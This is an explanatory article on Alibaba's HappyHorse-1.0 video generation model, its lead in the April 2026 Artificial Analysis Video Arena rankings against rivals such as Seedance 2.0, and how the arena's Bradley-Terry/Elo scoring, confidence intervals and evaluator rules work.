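# HappyHorse-1.0: Alibaba's video model and its first place in the Artificial Analysis Video Arena

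## What happened in April 2026, and the companies involved

HappyHorse-1.0 is an AI model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that makes short videos with sound. It first appeared without its maker's name. Around 7 April 2026 it reached first place in two rankings run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. One ranking was for clips made from a written prompt and the other for clips made from a still image, both judged without sound. Alibaba identified itself as the maker on 10 April, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026). The team belonged to Alibaba Token Hub (ATH), a business group that Alibaba had set up the month before, and the model was still in a closed beta, a trial for selected users. Paid access for developers and companies opened on 27 April, according to van Weelie (2026),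 in *Alibaba Launches HappyHorse-1.0*. They could use the model through an API, which lets one piece of software call another.

### What a video generation model does

A video generation model turns a written prompt, such as a description of a cyclist crossing a street in the rain, into a clip a few seconds long. Most of these models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. The frames must also be consistent with one another. For example, a face must still look like the same person's when the head turns, and a cup that falls off a table must land somewhere. Generating video takes far more computing than generating a paragraph of text or a single image, which is one reason the clips are short.

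In text-to-video, the model works only from a written prompt, so it invents the people, setting and lighting. In image-to-video, the user also supplies a still picture that starts the clip, and the model has to preserve what is in the picture while adding plausible motion. A shop with a product photograph, or a director with a finished storyboard frame, will usually want image-to-video. Artificial Analysis ranks models separately for each task because a model can be strong at one and weaker at the other.

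Early video generators produced silent clips, so users had to add voices, footsteps and music separately. Dialogue was the hardest to add because it had to match the speakers' lips. By autumn 2025, sound had become a main selling point. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) advertises "synchronized dialogue and sound effects" in its opening lines. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, followed in February 2026 with Seedance 2.0, which generates picture and sound together, an approach known as joint audio-video generation. It can produce lip-synced speech in several languages, music and background noise.

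A person who prefers one clip to another may be reacting to the voice and not the image, so Artificial Analysis keeps separate silent and audio leaderboards for each of the two tasks, four in all. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, a spring 2026 article in The Batch, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed HappyHorse-1.0 first on three of them. Seedance 2.0 led the fourth, image-to-video with sound.

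### The ranking and the rivals

The four boards make up the Artificial Analysis Video Arena. Visitors see two clips that different models made from the same input and pick the better one without knowing which model made which. Artificial Analysis uses these choices to calculate an Elo score for each model, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. It also lists some models under made-up names while their makers are undisclosed, and HappyHorse entered the arena this way.

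On 8 April the top four models on the silent text-to-video leaderboard were, in order, HappyHorse-1.0, Seedance 2.0, SkyReels V4 and Kling 3.0, according to *Happy Horse 1.0* (2026), a post on the developer site dev.to. Once HappyHorse's origin was known, it was clear that all four were Chinese.

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was the leading video model at the time. Users can give it text along with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, and tell it to copy a face, camera movement or style from them. It can also edit part of an existing video or extend it forwards or backwards. Its output runs from 4 to 15 seconds at up to 720 pixels on the shorter edge. One clip can contain several shots, and the model generates them in a single pass, which helps keep characters and scenes consistent. ByteDance has not disclosed the model's size, training data or architecture details. It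 has acknowledged weaknesses in fine detail, scenes with several subjects and legible text, and that the audio can be distorted.

ByteDance's larger advantage may have been distribution. It owns CapCut, a video-editing app with a reported 736 million monthly mobile users. In late March, it began adding Seedance 2.0 to the app outside China, according to the OECD's *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026). When HappyHorse overtook Seedance on the leaderboards for video without audio, ByteDance was rolling Seedance out to paying CapCut users on several continents, while HappyHorse was open only to its testers.

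Kling 3.0 comes from Kuaishou, which runs one of China's big short-video apps. According to an AI-generated digest attached to the Caixin article, Kuaishou's Kling business had annualized revenue of $240 million. If that is right, Kuaishou was selling generated video on a large scale. SkyReels V4 comes from Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun Tech.

The American models ranked lower. Google's current model was Veo 3.1, but Yicai Global (2026) named Veo 3 Fast, a faster variant of the previous version, among the models HappyHorse had passed. OpenAI's best model, Sora 2 Pro, ranked 19th on the text-to-video board around the end of March, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, also in The Batch.

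Alibaba already had a family of video models, Wan, before HappyHorse, and Caixin's digest lists Wan2.7-Video among the models the company released after its March reorganization. The anonymous entry was therefore competing with another Alibaba model as well as with ByteDance and Kuaishou. Alibaba released HappyHorse 1.1 on 22 June with changes to motion, consistency, prompt-following, image quality and sound, according to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *阿里巴巴发布视频生成模型HappyHorse 1.1*. In December it released HappyWan, whose name combines those of the two families. HappyWan can generate 45 seconds of video in one go, three times the maximum for Seedance 2.0, according to the business outlet 第一财经's *阿里巴巴新一代视频生成大模型HappyWan正式发布* (2026).

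### OpenAI gives up Sora

On 24 March, two weeks before HappyHorse appeared, OpenAI told employees that it would discontinue the app, website and API for Sora, the best-known name in AI video. The company said it wanted to focus its staff and computing power on fewer projects, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The Sora researchers would move to world simulation, which models how physical objects behave, as a basis for robotics.

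OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025 as a kind of social network where people could insert themselves into generated clips. The app topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 downloads had fallen 45%.

The usage and cost figures come from the Wall Street Journal, not OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, the app grew to about a million users, then dropped to around 500,000 and never recovered, while costing about a million dollars a day. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts Sora's losses at about a million dollars a day, which is a stronger claim because Sora also brought in some subscription money. Sora's economics were poor either way. A million dollars a day spread over half a million daily users is two dollars per user per day, or roughly $60 a month. The cheaper of the two ChatGPT subscriptions that included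 Sora 2 cost $20 a month and had to pay for everything else in ChatGPT too.

Sora's shutdown also ended a deal with Disney, which was to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. A source told Axios that no money changed hands.

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September for the end of the API, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. HappyHorse's API opened the day after the app closed. Nothing suggests that Alibaba planned the timing, but developers who had built on Sora now had a deadline for finding a replacement. The withdrawal may not be final. By mid-October, The Information's newsletter had run the headline *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

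### Seedance 2.0 and the Hollywood studios

Disney was still preparing to license its characters to OpenAI when it found them appearing in ByteDance's model without a license. ByteDance presented Seedance 2.0 in a blog post on 12 February 2026. A day earlier, a user, Ruairi Robinson, had posted a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt and said it took a two-line prompt. Other users made scenes with superheroes and video-game characters, and some drew millions of views. Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the major Hollywood studios' trade body, accused ByteDance of launching the service "without meaningful safeguards against infringement" (Mann, 2026, *MPA’s Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement*).

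The complaints concerned both copyright and likeness. Studios hold copyright in films and characters, so a clip with a recognizable Marvel hero concerns them, while different laws protect an actor's likeness. Six studios demanded that ByteDance stop training on copyrighted material and block users from generating clips based on it. A filter on prompts and uploads could partly meet the second demand, but it would not change the training data.

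Disney took the first formal step by sending ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over characters from franchises such as Marvel and Star Wars, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). On 16 February, AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026) quoted ByteDance's promise to "strengthen current safeguards", but the company did not explain what it would change. On 20 February the MPA sent its own letter, alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". It was the MPA's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

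When Seedance 2.0 reached CapCut, ByteDance blocked uploads of images with real faces or copyrighted characters and put an invisible watermark on the output. It was unclear whether those limits also applied to people who used the model through other companies' services. The dispute was still open in April, when HappyHorse took the lead.

On 17 August the MPA and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding on safeguards for Seedance and for Seedream, ByteDance's image generator, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). The memorandum covers the models as offered in TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina (ByteDance's web tool for generating images and video), "among others", according to VideoAge International. ByteDance had released Seedance 2.5 in July, reportedly with the new protections in place, according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance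 and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026).

Knapp (2026) pointed out in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* that the two sides did not share specific details, so it is hard to tell how much the studios won. In their public statements, Rivkin and ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, spoke of guardrails and continued cooperation, but neither mentioned the demand about training data. The memorandum appears to be the latest step between the studios and ByteDance.

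In early October a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a separate suit by YouTube creators who allege that ByteDance scraped millions of their videos to train its video generators, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. The ruling means only that the claims are plausible enough to proceed. The Hollywood studios did not bring this suit, and MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) names MagicVideo, not Seedance, as an example of the models involved.

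### Timeline, April to December 2026

- **Around 7 April:** HappyHorse-1.0, its maker undisclosed, leads the silent boards for text-to-video and image-to-video.
- **10 April:** Alibaba says that it made the model.
- **26 April:** OpenAI closes the Sora app and website.
- **27 April:** Developers and companies get API access to HappyHorse-1.0.
- **22 June:** Alibaba releases HappyHorse 1.1.
- **July:** ByteDance releases Seedance 2.5.
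- **17 August:** ByteDance and the MPA sign their memorandum on copyright safeguards.
- **24 September:** OpenAI's announced closing date for the Sora API.
- **Early October:** A judge lets the YouTube creators' suit against ByteDance go ahead.
- **8 December:** Chinese media report Alibaba's release of HappyWan.

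## How the Video Arena turns votes into a ranking

The Video Arena's voting rules have changed since April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* gives the fullest public account of them, and in early December 2026 it covered version 2.1.

### One matchup, from prompt to vote

A text-to-video matchup begins with a prompt from a set that Artificial Analysis keeps. Each prompt has two main tags, one for a use case, such as advertising, and one for a capability, such as physics. The system picks a combination of tags, with every combination equally likely, and then a random prompt with those tags. For advertising and physics, the prompt might describe a perfume bottle splashing into shallow water.

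The system then takes two models' clips of that prompt. Artificial Analysis generates all the clips itself, so a maker cannot send in its best ones. Each clip is ten seconds of widescreen video at 1080p and 24 frames per second, or the closest setting the model supports. If users can choose a model's seed, a number that determines the starting noise, the company sets it to 42. It leaves more technical settings, such as the number of denoising steps, at the maker's default. If the maker recommends prompt enhancement, the company turns it on. Software then rewrites the prompt in more detail before the model starts work, so part of a model's advantage may come from the rewriting.

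The evaluator sees the two unlabelled clips, randomly assigned to left and right. Both play at full size in one player, and the evaluator switches between them. Short hints describe what the prompt is meant to test, which in the perfume example might be how the water moves. For image-to-video, the starting image appears beside the prompt so the evaluator can check how closely each clip follows it.

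On the audio boards, Artificial Analysis asks evaluators to wear headphones and judge the sound too. It first adjusts each clip to about −18 LUFS (a standard unit of perceived loudness), because a clip could otherwise win just by being louder. It turns the whole soundtrack up or down by a fixed amount, which keeps the model's balance between speech, music and effects.

The evaluator can vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds. Artificial Analysis adds the vote to the others for that board, and it recalculates the ratings every hour. A vote records which clip the evaluator preferred but not by how much, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

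### What a gap in scores means

Artificial Analysis turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every video model a single positive number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A preferred to B) = a / (a + b)

A model with strength 3 should beat a model with strength 1 in three votes out of four. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 300 and 100 would give the same prediction.

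Strengths are awkward to read because they multiply, so leaderboards convert them to an Elo scale, on which differences matter instead of ratios. The scale comes from chess. A model's strength is 10 raised to the power of its score divided by 400. Putting that into the first formula and dividing top and bottom by a gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's score minus B's. With no gap, the chance is 50%. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

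In April, WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to video models, reported a 5-point gap between HappyHorse-1.0 and Seedance 2.0 at the top of the board for text-to-video with sound, and called it a tie. Without sound, the two models' early scores in WaveSpeedAI's *Agnes-Video-V2.0 Lands at $0.30/min* were about 60 points apart. By 16 June that gap had grown to 84 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which also gave the leading scores without sound.

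For the 60-point gap, 60/400 is 0.15, and 10 to the power of −0.15 is about 0.708. Dividing 1 by 1.708 gives 0.585, or 58.5%.

| Gap | 10^(−gap/400) | Chance that the higher-scoring model wins a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.972 | 50.7% |
| 60 points | 0.708 | 58.5% |
| 84 points | 0.617 | 61.9% |

With an 84-point lead, the top model would still lose 38 of every 100 votes against the model below it. These predictions are averages over all prompts and evaluators, so they do not mean that the higher-scoring model is better for 62% of users or projects.

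A score gap is also different from a gap in win rates. In Artificial Analysis's earlier arena for image generators, Midjourney v6 won 71% of its matches and Stable Diffusion 3 won 67%, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*, an article in The Batch. Their scores were 1,176 and 1,156, so Midjourney should have won about 53% of votes against Stable Diffusion. Both models had high win rates because they mostly faced weaker opponents. Bradley-Terry scores account for the strength of a model's opponents, while plain win rates do not.

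### Fitting three models by hand

Suppose voters compare three models, A, B and C, 100 times per pair. A beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40, and B beats C by 60 to 40. A then has 120 wins, B has 100 and C has 80.

No set of three scores can reproduce all of these results. A 60–40 result on its own implies a gap of about 70 points. If A is 70 points above B and B is 70 above C, then A is 140 above C and should beat it about 69 to 31, but A won only 60 to 40.

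The solution is the set of scores that makes all the votes together most likely. Under Bradley-Terry, these scores make every model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. In this example, A's wins and losses mirror C's, so B's score must be halfway between theirs. The only remaining unknown is the gap between neighbouring scores, which takes a few guesses to find.

| Gap between neighbours | A's predicted wins over B | A's predicted wins over C | Total (actual: 120) |
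|---|---|---|---|
| 70 points | 59.9 | 69.1 | 129.1 |
| 40 points | 55.7 | 61.3 | 117.0 |
| 47 points | 56.7 | 63.2 | 119.9 |

A gap of 70 points predicts too many wins for A and a gap of 40 predicts too few, while 47 is almost exactly right. If B's score is 1,000, A's is 1,047 and C's is 953. These scores predict that A beats B 57–43, when the actual result was 60–40, and that A beats C 63–37. They predict too few wins for A over B and too many over C, so the errors cancel out in A's total.

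The same calculation can compare models that voters have never seen side by side. Without the votes between A and C, it would put A about 141 points above C, based only on their results against B. Including those votes reduces the gap to 94. A new model can therefore get a score before it has been compared with every other model, though the score may shift as it is compared with more of them.

A single score per model also cannot reflect how a model does against a particular opponent. In the example, C might do unusually well against A because it is better at faces, even though A is better at most other things.

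Artificial Analysis fits all the votes at once with Bradley-Terry, so its scores are "Elo" only in the scale they use. Chess ratings are usually updated after each game instead. The winner takes points from the loser, and the number depends on how surprising the result was and on a setting called K. If two equal players meet, the winner gains 16 points when K is 32 but only 5 when K is 10. The final ratings can also depend on the order of the games. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers who compared ranking methods found that Elo rankings depended heavily on settings such as K, whereas Bradley-Terry has none for the user to choose.

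The University of Michigan researchers thought Bradley-Terry could be the best choice for large datasets where every AI has the same number of comparisons. The Video Arena has plenty of votes but spreads them unevenly. On the June board for text-to-video with sound, Seedance 2.0 had 8,194 samples and the newly added Agnes-Video-V2.0 had 1,295. The method can still be used with uneven numbers, but scores based on fewer votes are less certain.

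### Confidence intervals and the range column

If 100 people compare two clips and split 60–40, chance may account for much of the difference. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true preference rate runs from about 50% to 70%, which corresponds to an Elo gap of 3 to 144 points. With 10,000 votes and the same split, the interval narrows to about 64 to 77 points. Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many votes.

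On the June board, most models with sound had intervals of about 9 or 10 points on either side of their scores. If the errors of two such models are roughly independent, the gap between their scores is uncertain by about 13 or 14 points in either direction. Chance could easily produce a 5-point gap, but not one of 60 or 84 points, so WaveSpeedAI was right to treat the two models as tied on sound.

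Artificial Analysis calculates the intervals as if every vote were independent, but one evaluator may vote many times with the same tastes, and many votes may concern the same prompt. It acknowledges that the intervals may therefore be slightly too narrow. They also cover only the uncertainty from a limited number of votes. If evaluators as a group prefer something that professional filmmakers dislike, more votes will not correct for it.

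In the autumn, the company widened its intervals to include the uncertainty in all the other models' scores, since a win over a rival is weaker evidence if the rival's own strength is uncertain. Veo 3.1's interval on the image-to-video board with sound was ±7 on 24 August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, and ±17 by 26 October, according to its *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*. The number of samples had fallen from 8,428 to 3,499, but that alone would have widened the interval only to about ±11. The new method probably accounts for most of the rest.

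The leaderboards also have a "range" column, which gives the ranks a model could plausibly hold. On its overall leaderboards, Artificial Analysis now calculates the range by simulation. Such a simulation draws a plausible score for every model, ranks the models, and repeats this many times to see where each one places. Arena, a rival company with its own leaderboards, publishes a similar "rank spread", which gives the best and worst ranks consistent with all the models' confidence intervals.

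The October image-to-video board with sound shows why the column is useful. MiniMax H3 was first with 1,140 points and a range of 1 to 6, while Seedance 2.0 was seventh with 1,121 and a range of 2 to 7. A 19-point gap corresponds to an expected vote split of about 53–47, so the order of the first seven models meant little. FLUX 3 was eighth with 1,086 and a range of exactly 8, so there was a real break between seventh and eighth that the ranks alone would not show.

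### Why scores from different boards do not compare

The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change them. Artificial Analysis therefore sets the scale by fixing one model, the anchor, at 1,000 and measuring the others against it. The anchor has no confidence interval because its score is fixed.

On the June text-to-video board with sound, the anchor was Seedance 1.5 pro, an older ByteDance model. On the version 2.1 text-to-video boards, it is the 1080p Pro version of Kling 3.0. A stronger anchor lowers all the other scores even if the models haven't changed.

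Adjusting for the new anchor is not enough to convert most old scores. On the image-to-video board with sound, Kling 3.0 had 1,072 points in August, when Seedance 1.5 pro was the anchor. By 26 October, Kling was the anchor, at 1,000. If nothing else had changed, every model's score would have fallen by 72 points, but most changed by a different amount.

| Model | August score | August score minus 72 | October score |
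|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | 1,072 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,111 | 1,039 | 1,067 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,084 | 1,012 | 1,028 |
| PixVerse V6 | 1,065 | 993 | 1,024 |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | 1,060 | 988 | 1,016 |
| Vidu Q3 Turbo | 1,039 | 967 | 967 |

Four of the five other models gained 16 to 31 points relative to Kling. Some of that may be due to chance, but the anchor, the votes and the list of models had all changed, so no single correction can convert an August score into an October one.

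Scores with and without sound cannot be compared either, even on the same day, because the two boards have separate votes and scales. Only the gaps between models' scores on the same board can be interpreted. On 16 June, Kling 3.0 had 1,250 points for text-to-video without sound and 1,093 with it, but this does not mean that sound made its clips worse.

Other companies' leaderboards also differ in prompts, voters and generation settings. In spring 2026 Arena gave Seedance 2.0 a preliminary text-to-video score of 1,460 and HappyHorse-1.0 one of 1,444, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Artificial Analysis' text-to-video boards rank the two in the opposite order. Arena's higher scores don't show that its voters liked either model more than Artificial Analysis' voters did. The difference in order is meaningful, though a 16-point gap predicts only a 52–48 split in votes.

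The size of a point can also vary between scales. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments for AI developers, has published two scores for each video model, both calculated from the same matches. Veo 3 led Sora by 422 points in the Bradley-Terry column and by 125 in the Elo column. On the Video Arena's scale, a 422-point lead would mean winning 92% of votes, but Veo 3 won only about 60% of all its matches. Rapidata's Bradley-Terry points must therefore be smaller than the Video Arena's.

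### The rules in December 2026

By December, Artificial Analysis had six video boards. Four were for text-to-video and image-to-video, with and without sound, and two were for editing existing clips. Each has its own pool of votes. The company says it takes no payment for listing a model or for a favourable result.

To qualify, a model must have an API that is, or will be, open to the public. Demos and private installations do not count. Artificial Analysis can therefore test models before release, as it did with HappyHorse in April. It also labels an API "Modified" if it runs an altered version of the original model, usually to make it faster or cheaper, and may hide it from the default leaderboard. This prevents near-identical variants of one model from filling the board.

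The prompt set determines what "better" means in the ranking. Version 2.1 uses 1,000 prompts for each generation task with sound and 500 for each without. There are ten use cases, including online shopping, live-action film, architecture and social media, and ten capabilities:

- physics
- complex composition, such as the right number of objects in the right places
- human anatomy
- lighting and materials
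- several scenes or events in one clip
- camera control
- legible text
- consistency over time and space
- sound that matches the picture
- dialogue and lip sync

Ten use cases and ten capabilities make 100 combinations, so the text-to-video set with sound has about ten prompts for each combination. Equal sampling gives architecture as much weight as social media, regardless of demand. A company that makes only talking-head clips may find a category leaderboard more useful, because it applies the same calculation only to prompts for one use case or capability. Most prompts ask for a photorealistic style, so the overall scores are a weaker guide to how well models make cartoons or stop-motion.

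Artificial Analysis writes difficult prompts because the best models all handle simple requests well. A person reviews each prompt, and the company retires those that no longer separate the models. This makes the ranking more sensitive to differences between models, but may make those differences look larger than they would in everyday use. Two models could be 60 points apart on these prompts and still produce almost indistinguishable videos of a dog running along a beach.

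The category boards were apparently in use by late September. 机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型* (2026), a promotional article from a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Utopai X ranked second overall for text-to-video, with 1,150 points. It was first for physics and for matching sound to picture, and second for lighting and materials and for camera control. The film company Utopai Studios built the model by further training MiniMax H3. Utopai X beat the original in seven of the ten capabilities, and a single overall score would not have shown which ones.

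The most important rule is that Artificial Analysis now counts only votes from what it calls "validated private evaluators", people it has screened before they judge any clips. The public can still vote in the Video Arena, but those votes do not affect the rankings.

For text-to-video, the company also checks its evaluators. About one in five matchups in a session is a test with an answer that nearly everyone agrees on. If an evaluator fails the tests, the company throws out every vote from that session, and it never counts the test votes. In a session with four tests, someone clicking at random would have a one-in-sixteen chance of getting all four right. Artificial Analysis has not published how many mistakes it allows. It also has not published how many evaluators it has or how it recruits them, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the group resembles the people who use video models.

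Version 2.1 was a smaller update that kept version 2.0's text-to-video prompts, dropped a few models and introduced the new statistical method. Votes now count only if both models are on the version 2.1 list. If a model moves to a different host, votes on its earlier clips stop counting, since the new host's version may produce different results.

### Whose votes counted in April

In 2025 Artificial Analysis described its arenas as open to anyone, and its third-quarter report mentioned "millions of votes in our crowd-sourced arenas" (Artificial Analysis (2025)). In January 2026 its website still had a public voting page, where visitors could choose the left or right clip and were promised they would see which models they preferred. An early 2026 article in The Batch, *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, described the Video Arena as a blind test "judged by human viewers", which could mean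 the public or a selected panel. The article also disclosed that Andrew Ng, founder of The Batch's publisher, DeepLearning.AI, has a personal investment in Artificial Analysis.

On the archived leaderboard closest to HappyHorse's debut, dated 16 June, Artificial Analysis attributed the rankings to "blind user votes in the Artificial Analysis Video Arena". It used the same wording on the image-to-video leaderboard on 24 August, but by 26 October it credited "validated private evaluators" there instead. The anchor also changed at some point between those two dates.

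Artificial Analysis may have changed its wording and the votes it counts at different times. In October, it said that its image-to-video scores with sound used only private evaluators' votes, while the silent scores also included public votes cast before 1 January 2026. HappyHorse entered the arena in April, so none of its public votes counted under the October rules.

The January cutoff has two possible explanations. Artificial Analysis may have stopped counting public votes at the start of 2026 and left the old description on its website for months. In that case, private evaluators put HappyHorse in first place. Or it may have counted public votes through the spring and summer and removed them later, in which case the April ranking depended at least partly on public votes.

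Between August and October, Kling 3.0's sample count on the image-to-video board with sound fell from 14,773 to 5,211, and other models had similar drops. Removing public votes could have caused these drops, but the evidence is weak. At least a dozen of the 31 models on the August board had also disappeared by October, and the votes for matchups against them may have been removed too.

The voters who put HappyHorse first in April therefore cannot be identified. The safeguards of version 2.1, including the eight-second minimum and the test matchups, may not have applied then.

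## What HappyHorse-1.0 scored in April, with and without sound

HappyHorse-1.0's first reported scores in the Video Arena were 1,333 for text-to-video and 1,392 for image-to-video without sound, and 1,205 and 1,161 respectively with sound. It ranked first on both leaderboards without sound and second on both with sound, behind ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Dora (2026) copied these scores from the live leaderboards around 8 April for *What Is HappyHorse-1.0?*, a post on WaveSpeedAI's blog.

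Artificial Analysis updates its boards as votes come in, so the April scores below come from copies that journalists, bloggers and software companies made at the time. The text around the scores is sometimes careless. For example, a heading in *HappyHorse-1.0 vs Seedance 2.0* (2026), by the background-removal software company Cutout.Pro, lists Seedance first with 1,223 points, despite its lower score, and HappyHorse second with 1,233. But the scores are consistent across copies. Seedance's silent text-to-video score, for instance, is 1,273 or 1,274 in every copy.

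### The four boards from 7 to 27 April

Each cell in the table gives HappyHorse's score, then Seedance 2.0's. The percentage is HappyHorse's expected share of votes against Seedance, calculated with the formula for score gaps.

| Date | Text-to-video, silent | Image-to-video, silent | Text-to-video, with sound | Image-to-video, with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 April | 1,333 / 1,273 (59%) | 1,392 / 1,355 (55%) | 1,205 / 1,219 (48%) | 1,161 / 1,162 (50%) |
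| 8–9 April | 1,357 / 1,273 (62%) | 1,402 / 1,355 (57%) | 1,215 / 1,220 (49%) | 1,160 / 1,158 (50%) |
| 10 April | 1,374 / 1,273 (64%) | missing / 1,352 | 1,233 / 1,223 (51%) | 1,162 / 1,163 (50%) |
| Mid-April | 1,387 / 1,274 (66%) | 1,415 / 1,358 (58%) | 1,236 / 1,224 (52%) | 1,163 / 1,165 (50%) |
| Late April | 1,389 / 1,274 (66%) | HappyHorse first | HappyHorse first | 1,168 / 1,182 (48%) |

The second row comes from Dora's *Why Is HappyHorse-1.0 Suddenly #1 on Video Leaderboard?* (2026), and the mid-April row comes from Cutout.Pro's *Why HappyHorse-1.0 Hit #1 on the AI Video Leaderboard* (2026). In the last row, the silent text-to-video scores are from the website TensorFeed, around 27 April, and the rest is from *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

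The scores changed quickly at first. Wallstreetcn's *Mysterious "Happy Horse" Dominates Leaderboard, Crushing Seedance 2.0* (2026) already listed the scores without sound as 1,357 and 1,402 on 8 April, so Dora's first set of scores probably dates from the model's first hours on the leaderboard.

On 10 April, HappyHorse was missing from the image-to-video leaderboard without sound, which left Seedance in first place. Cutout.Pro found no official explanation for its absence. By mid-April, HappyHorse was back on the leaderboard with 1,415 points.

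### A clear lead without sound

The silent text-to-video board has the best records. The vote counts and 95% confidence intervals for 8 April come from *Happy Horse 1.0*, and HappyHorse's count for 10 April comes from a press release carried by Barchart (2026). The scores for 6 April, the day before the debut, come from Magic Hour's *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026).

| Date | HappyHorse-1.0 | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) |
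|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | not yet listed | 1,274 | 1,241 |
| 8 April | 1,355 ±11 (5,062 votes) | 1,273 ±8 (8,130 votes) | 1,242 ±9 (5,262 votes) |
| 10 April | 1,374 ±9 (7,932 votes) | 1,273 (about 8,400 votes) | – |
| Mid-April | 1,387 ±7 (over 13,500 votes) | 1,274 | 1,243 |

On 8 April HappyHorse led Seedance by 82 points, with an uncertainty of about 14 points either way when the two models' intervals are combined, so chance cannot explain the lead. With a lead of that size, HappyHorse should have won between 60% and 63% of its votes against Seedance. Against Kling 3.0, it should have won about 66% on 8 April and 70% by mid-April.

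The lead was also large compared with the differences among the other models. Machine Heart's *HappyHorse 1.0 Tops AI Video Ranking, Leaving Seedance 2.0 74 Points Behind*, written when HappyHorse had 1,347 points, noted that only about 70 points separated second place from nineteenth. HappyHorse led Seedance by as much as Seedance led Kling 2.6 Pro, a previous-generation model.

HappyHorse-1.0 had more than 5,000 votes only a day after joining the public leaderboard, so Artificial Analysis had probably been including it in matchups before then.

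The reason the score kept rising is less clear. If HappyHorse had 1,355 points after 5,062 votes and 1,387 after 13,500, the later votes alone would have given it roughly 1,406, about 50 points more than the early votes. That difference is too large to put down to chance. HappyHorse may have met a different mix of opponents or prompts after the first days, or the voters may have changed as news of the model spread. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

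HappyHorse scored higher in image-to-video than in text-to-video, but its lead was smaller. It was 37 points ahead of Seedance at first and 57 ahead in mid-April, about half its lead in text-to-video. The other models were also closer together. On Dora's first list, PixVerse V6 had 1,338 points and xAI's Grok Imagine Video had 1,333, both within about 20 points of Seedance. Kling 3.0 Omni, a version of Kling 3.0 that accepts more kinds of input, had 1,297, so HappyHorse should have won about 63% of the votes between the two.

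The lead may be smaller because the starting image fixes the people, setting and lighting, which leaves the models fewer ways to differ. The votes are not enough to tell whether this is the reason.

### Nearly level with sound

HappyHorse and Seedance were too close to rank reliably on the audio leaderboards. In text-to-video, Seedance led by 14 points and then by 5, before HappyHorse led by 10 and then by 12. In image-to-video, the gap was 1 or 2 points until late April, when Seedance led by 14. A 14-point gap corresponds to an expected vote split of only 52–48, and chance alone could produce a gap that size with the number of votes the two models had by June.

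Caixin's AI-generated digest on 10 April correctly described the audio result as a tie. Other accounts overstated HappyHorse's result. The press release on Barchart called it the only model leading both of Artificial Analysis's tracks, with and without sound. Machine Heart's *Alibaba’s HappyHorse-1.0 Tops AI Video Generation Leaderboard* also put it first on both, but added that its score was almost identical to Seedance's.

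Both statements hold for text-to-video from about 10 April. HappyHorse never led every category on the dates in the table, though the statements are easy to misread that way. Around 9 April it led image-to-video with sound by 2 points, while Seedance led text-to-video with sound. A day later, HappyHorse led text-to-video with sound and Seedance led image-to-video with sound. For most of April, HappyHorse led three of the four boards, and one of those leads was within the margin of error.

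### Why the lead over Seedance disappeared

An obvious explanation is that HappyHorse produced good video but poor sound. If so, it should also have lost ground to other models once voters could hear the clips.

In Artificial Analysis's text-to-video scores as of 16 June, adding sound changed HappyHorse's lead over Kling 3.0 only slightly but greatly increased Seedance's. HappyHorse led Kling by 107 points without sound and 118 with it, while Seedance's lead rose from 23 points to 118. At those scores, HappyHorse would be expected to win about 65% of votes against Kling with or without sound, while Seedance's expected share rises from 53% to 66%. The pattern is the same against Kling 3.0 Omni and Grok Imagine Video. HappyHorse's leads over them changed by 13 points or less, while Seedance's grew by 71 and 93.

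So HappyHorse did about as well with sound as without, while Seedance did much better with it. HappyHorse's leads over Kling and Grok did not shrink with sound, and they would have if sound simply distracted people from the pictures.

Voters don't give reasons, so we can only guess what they liked about Seedance's sound. Timing could matter as much as sound quality. Machine Heart reproduced several prompts from HappyHorse clips that people shared in the first days, and some specified the sound. One described a cat tapping its reflection in a toaster, with paw taps and a confused meow. In a clip like that, the picture would also look wrong if the sound of a tap came half a second late.

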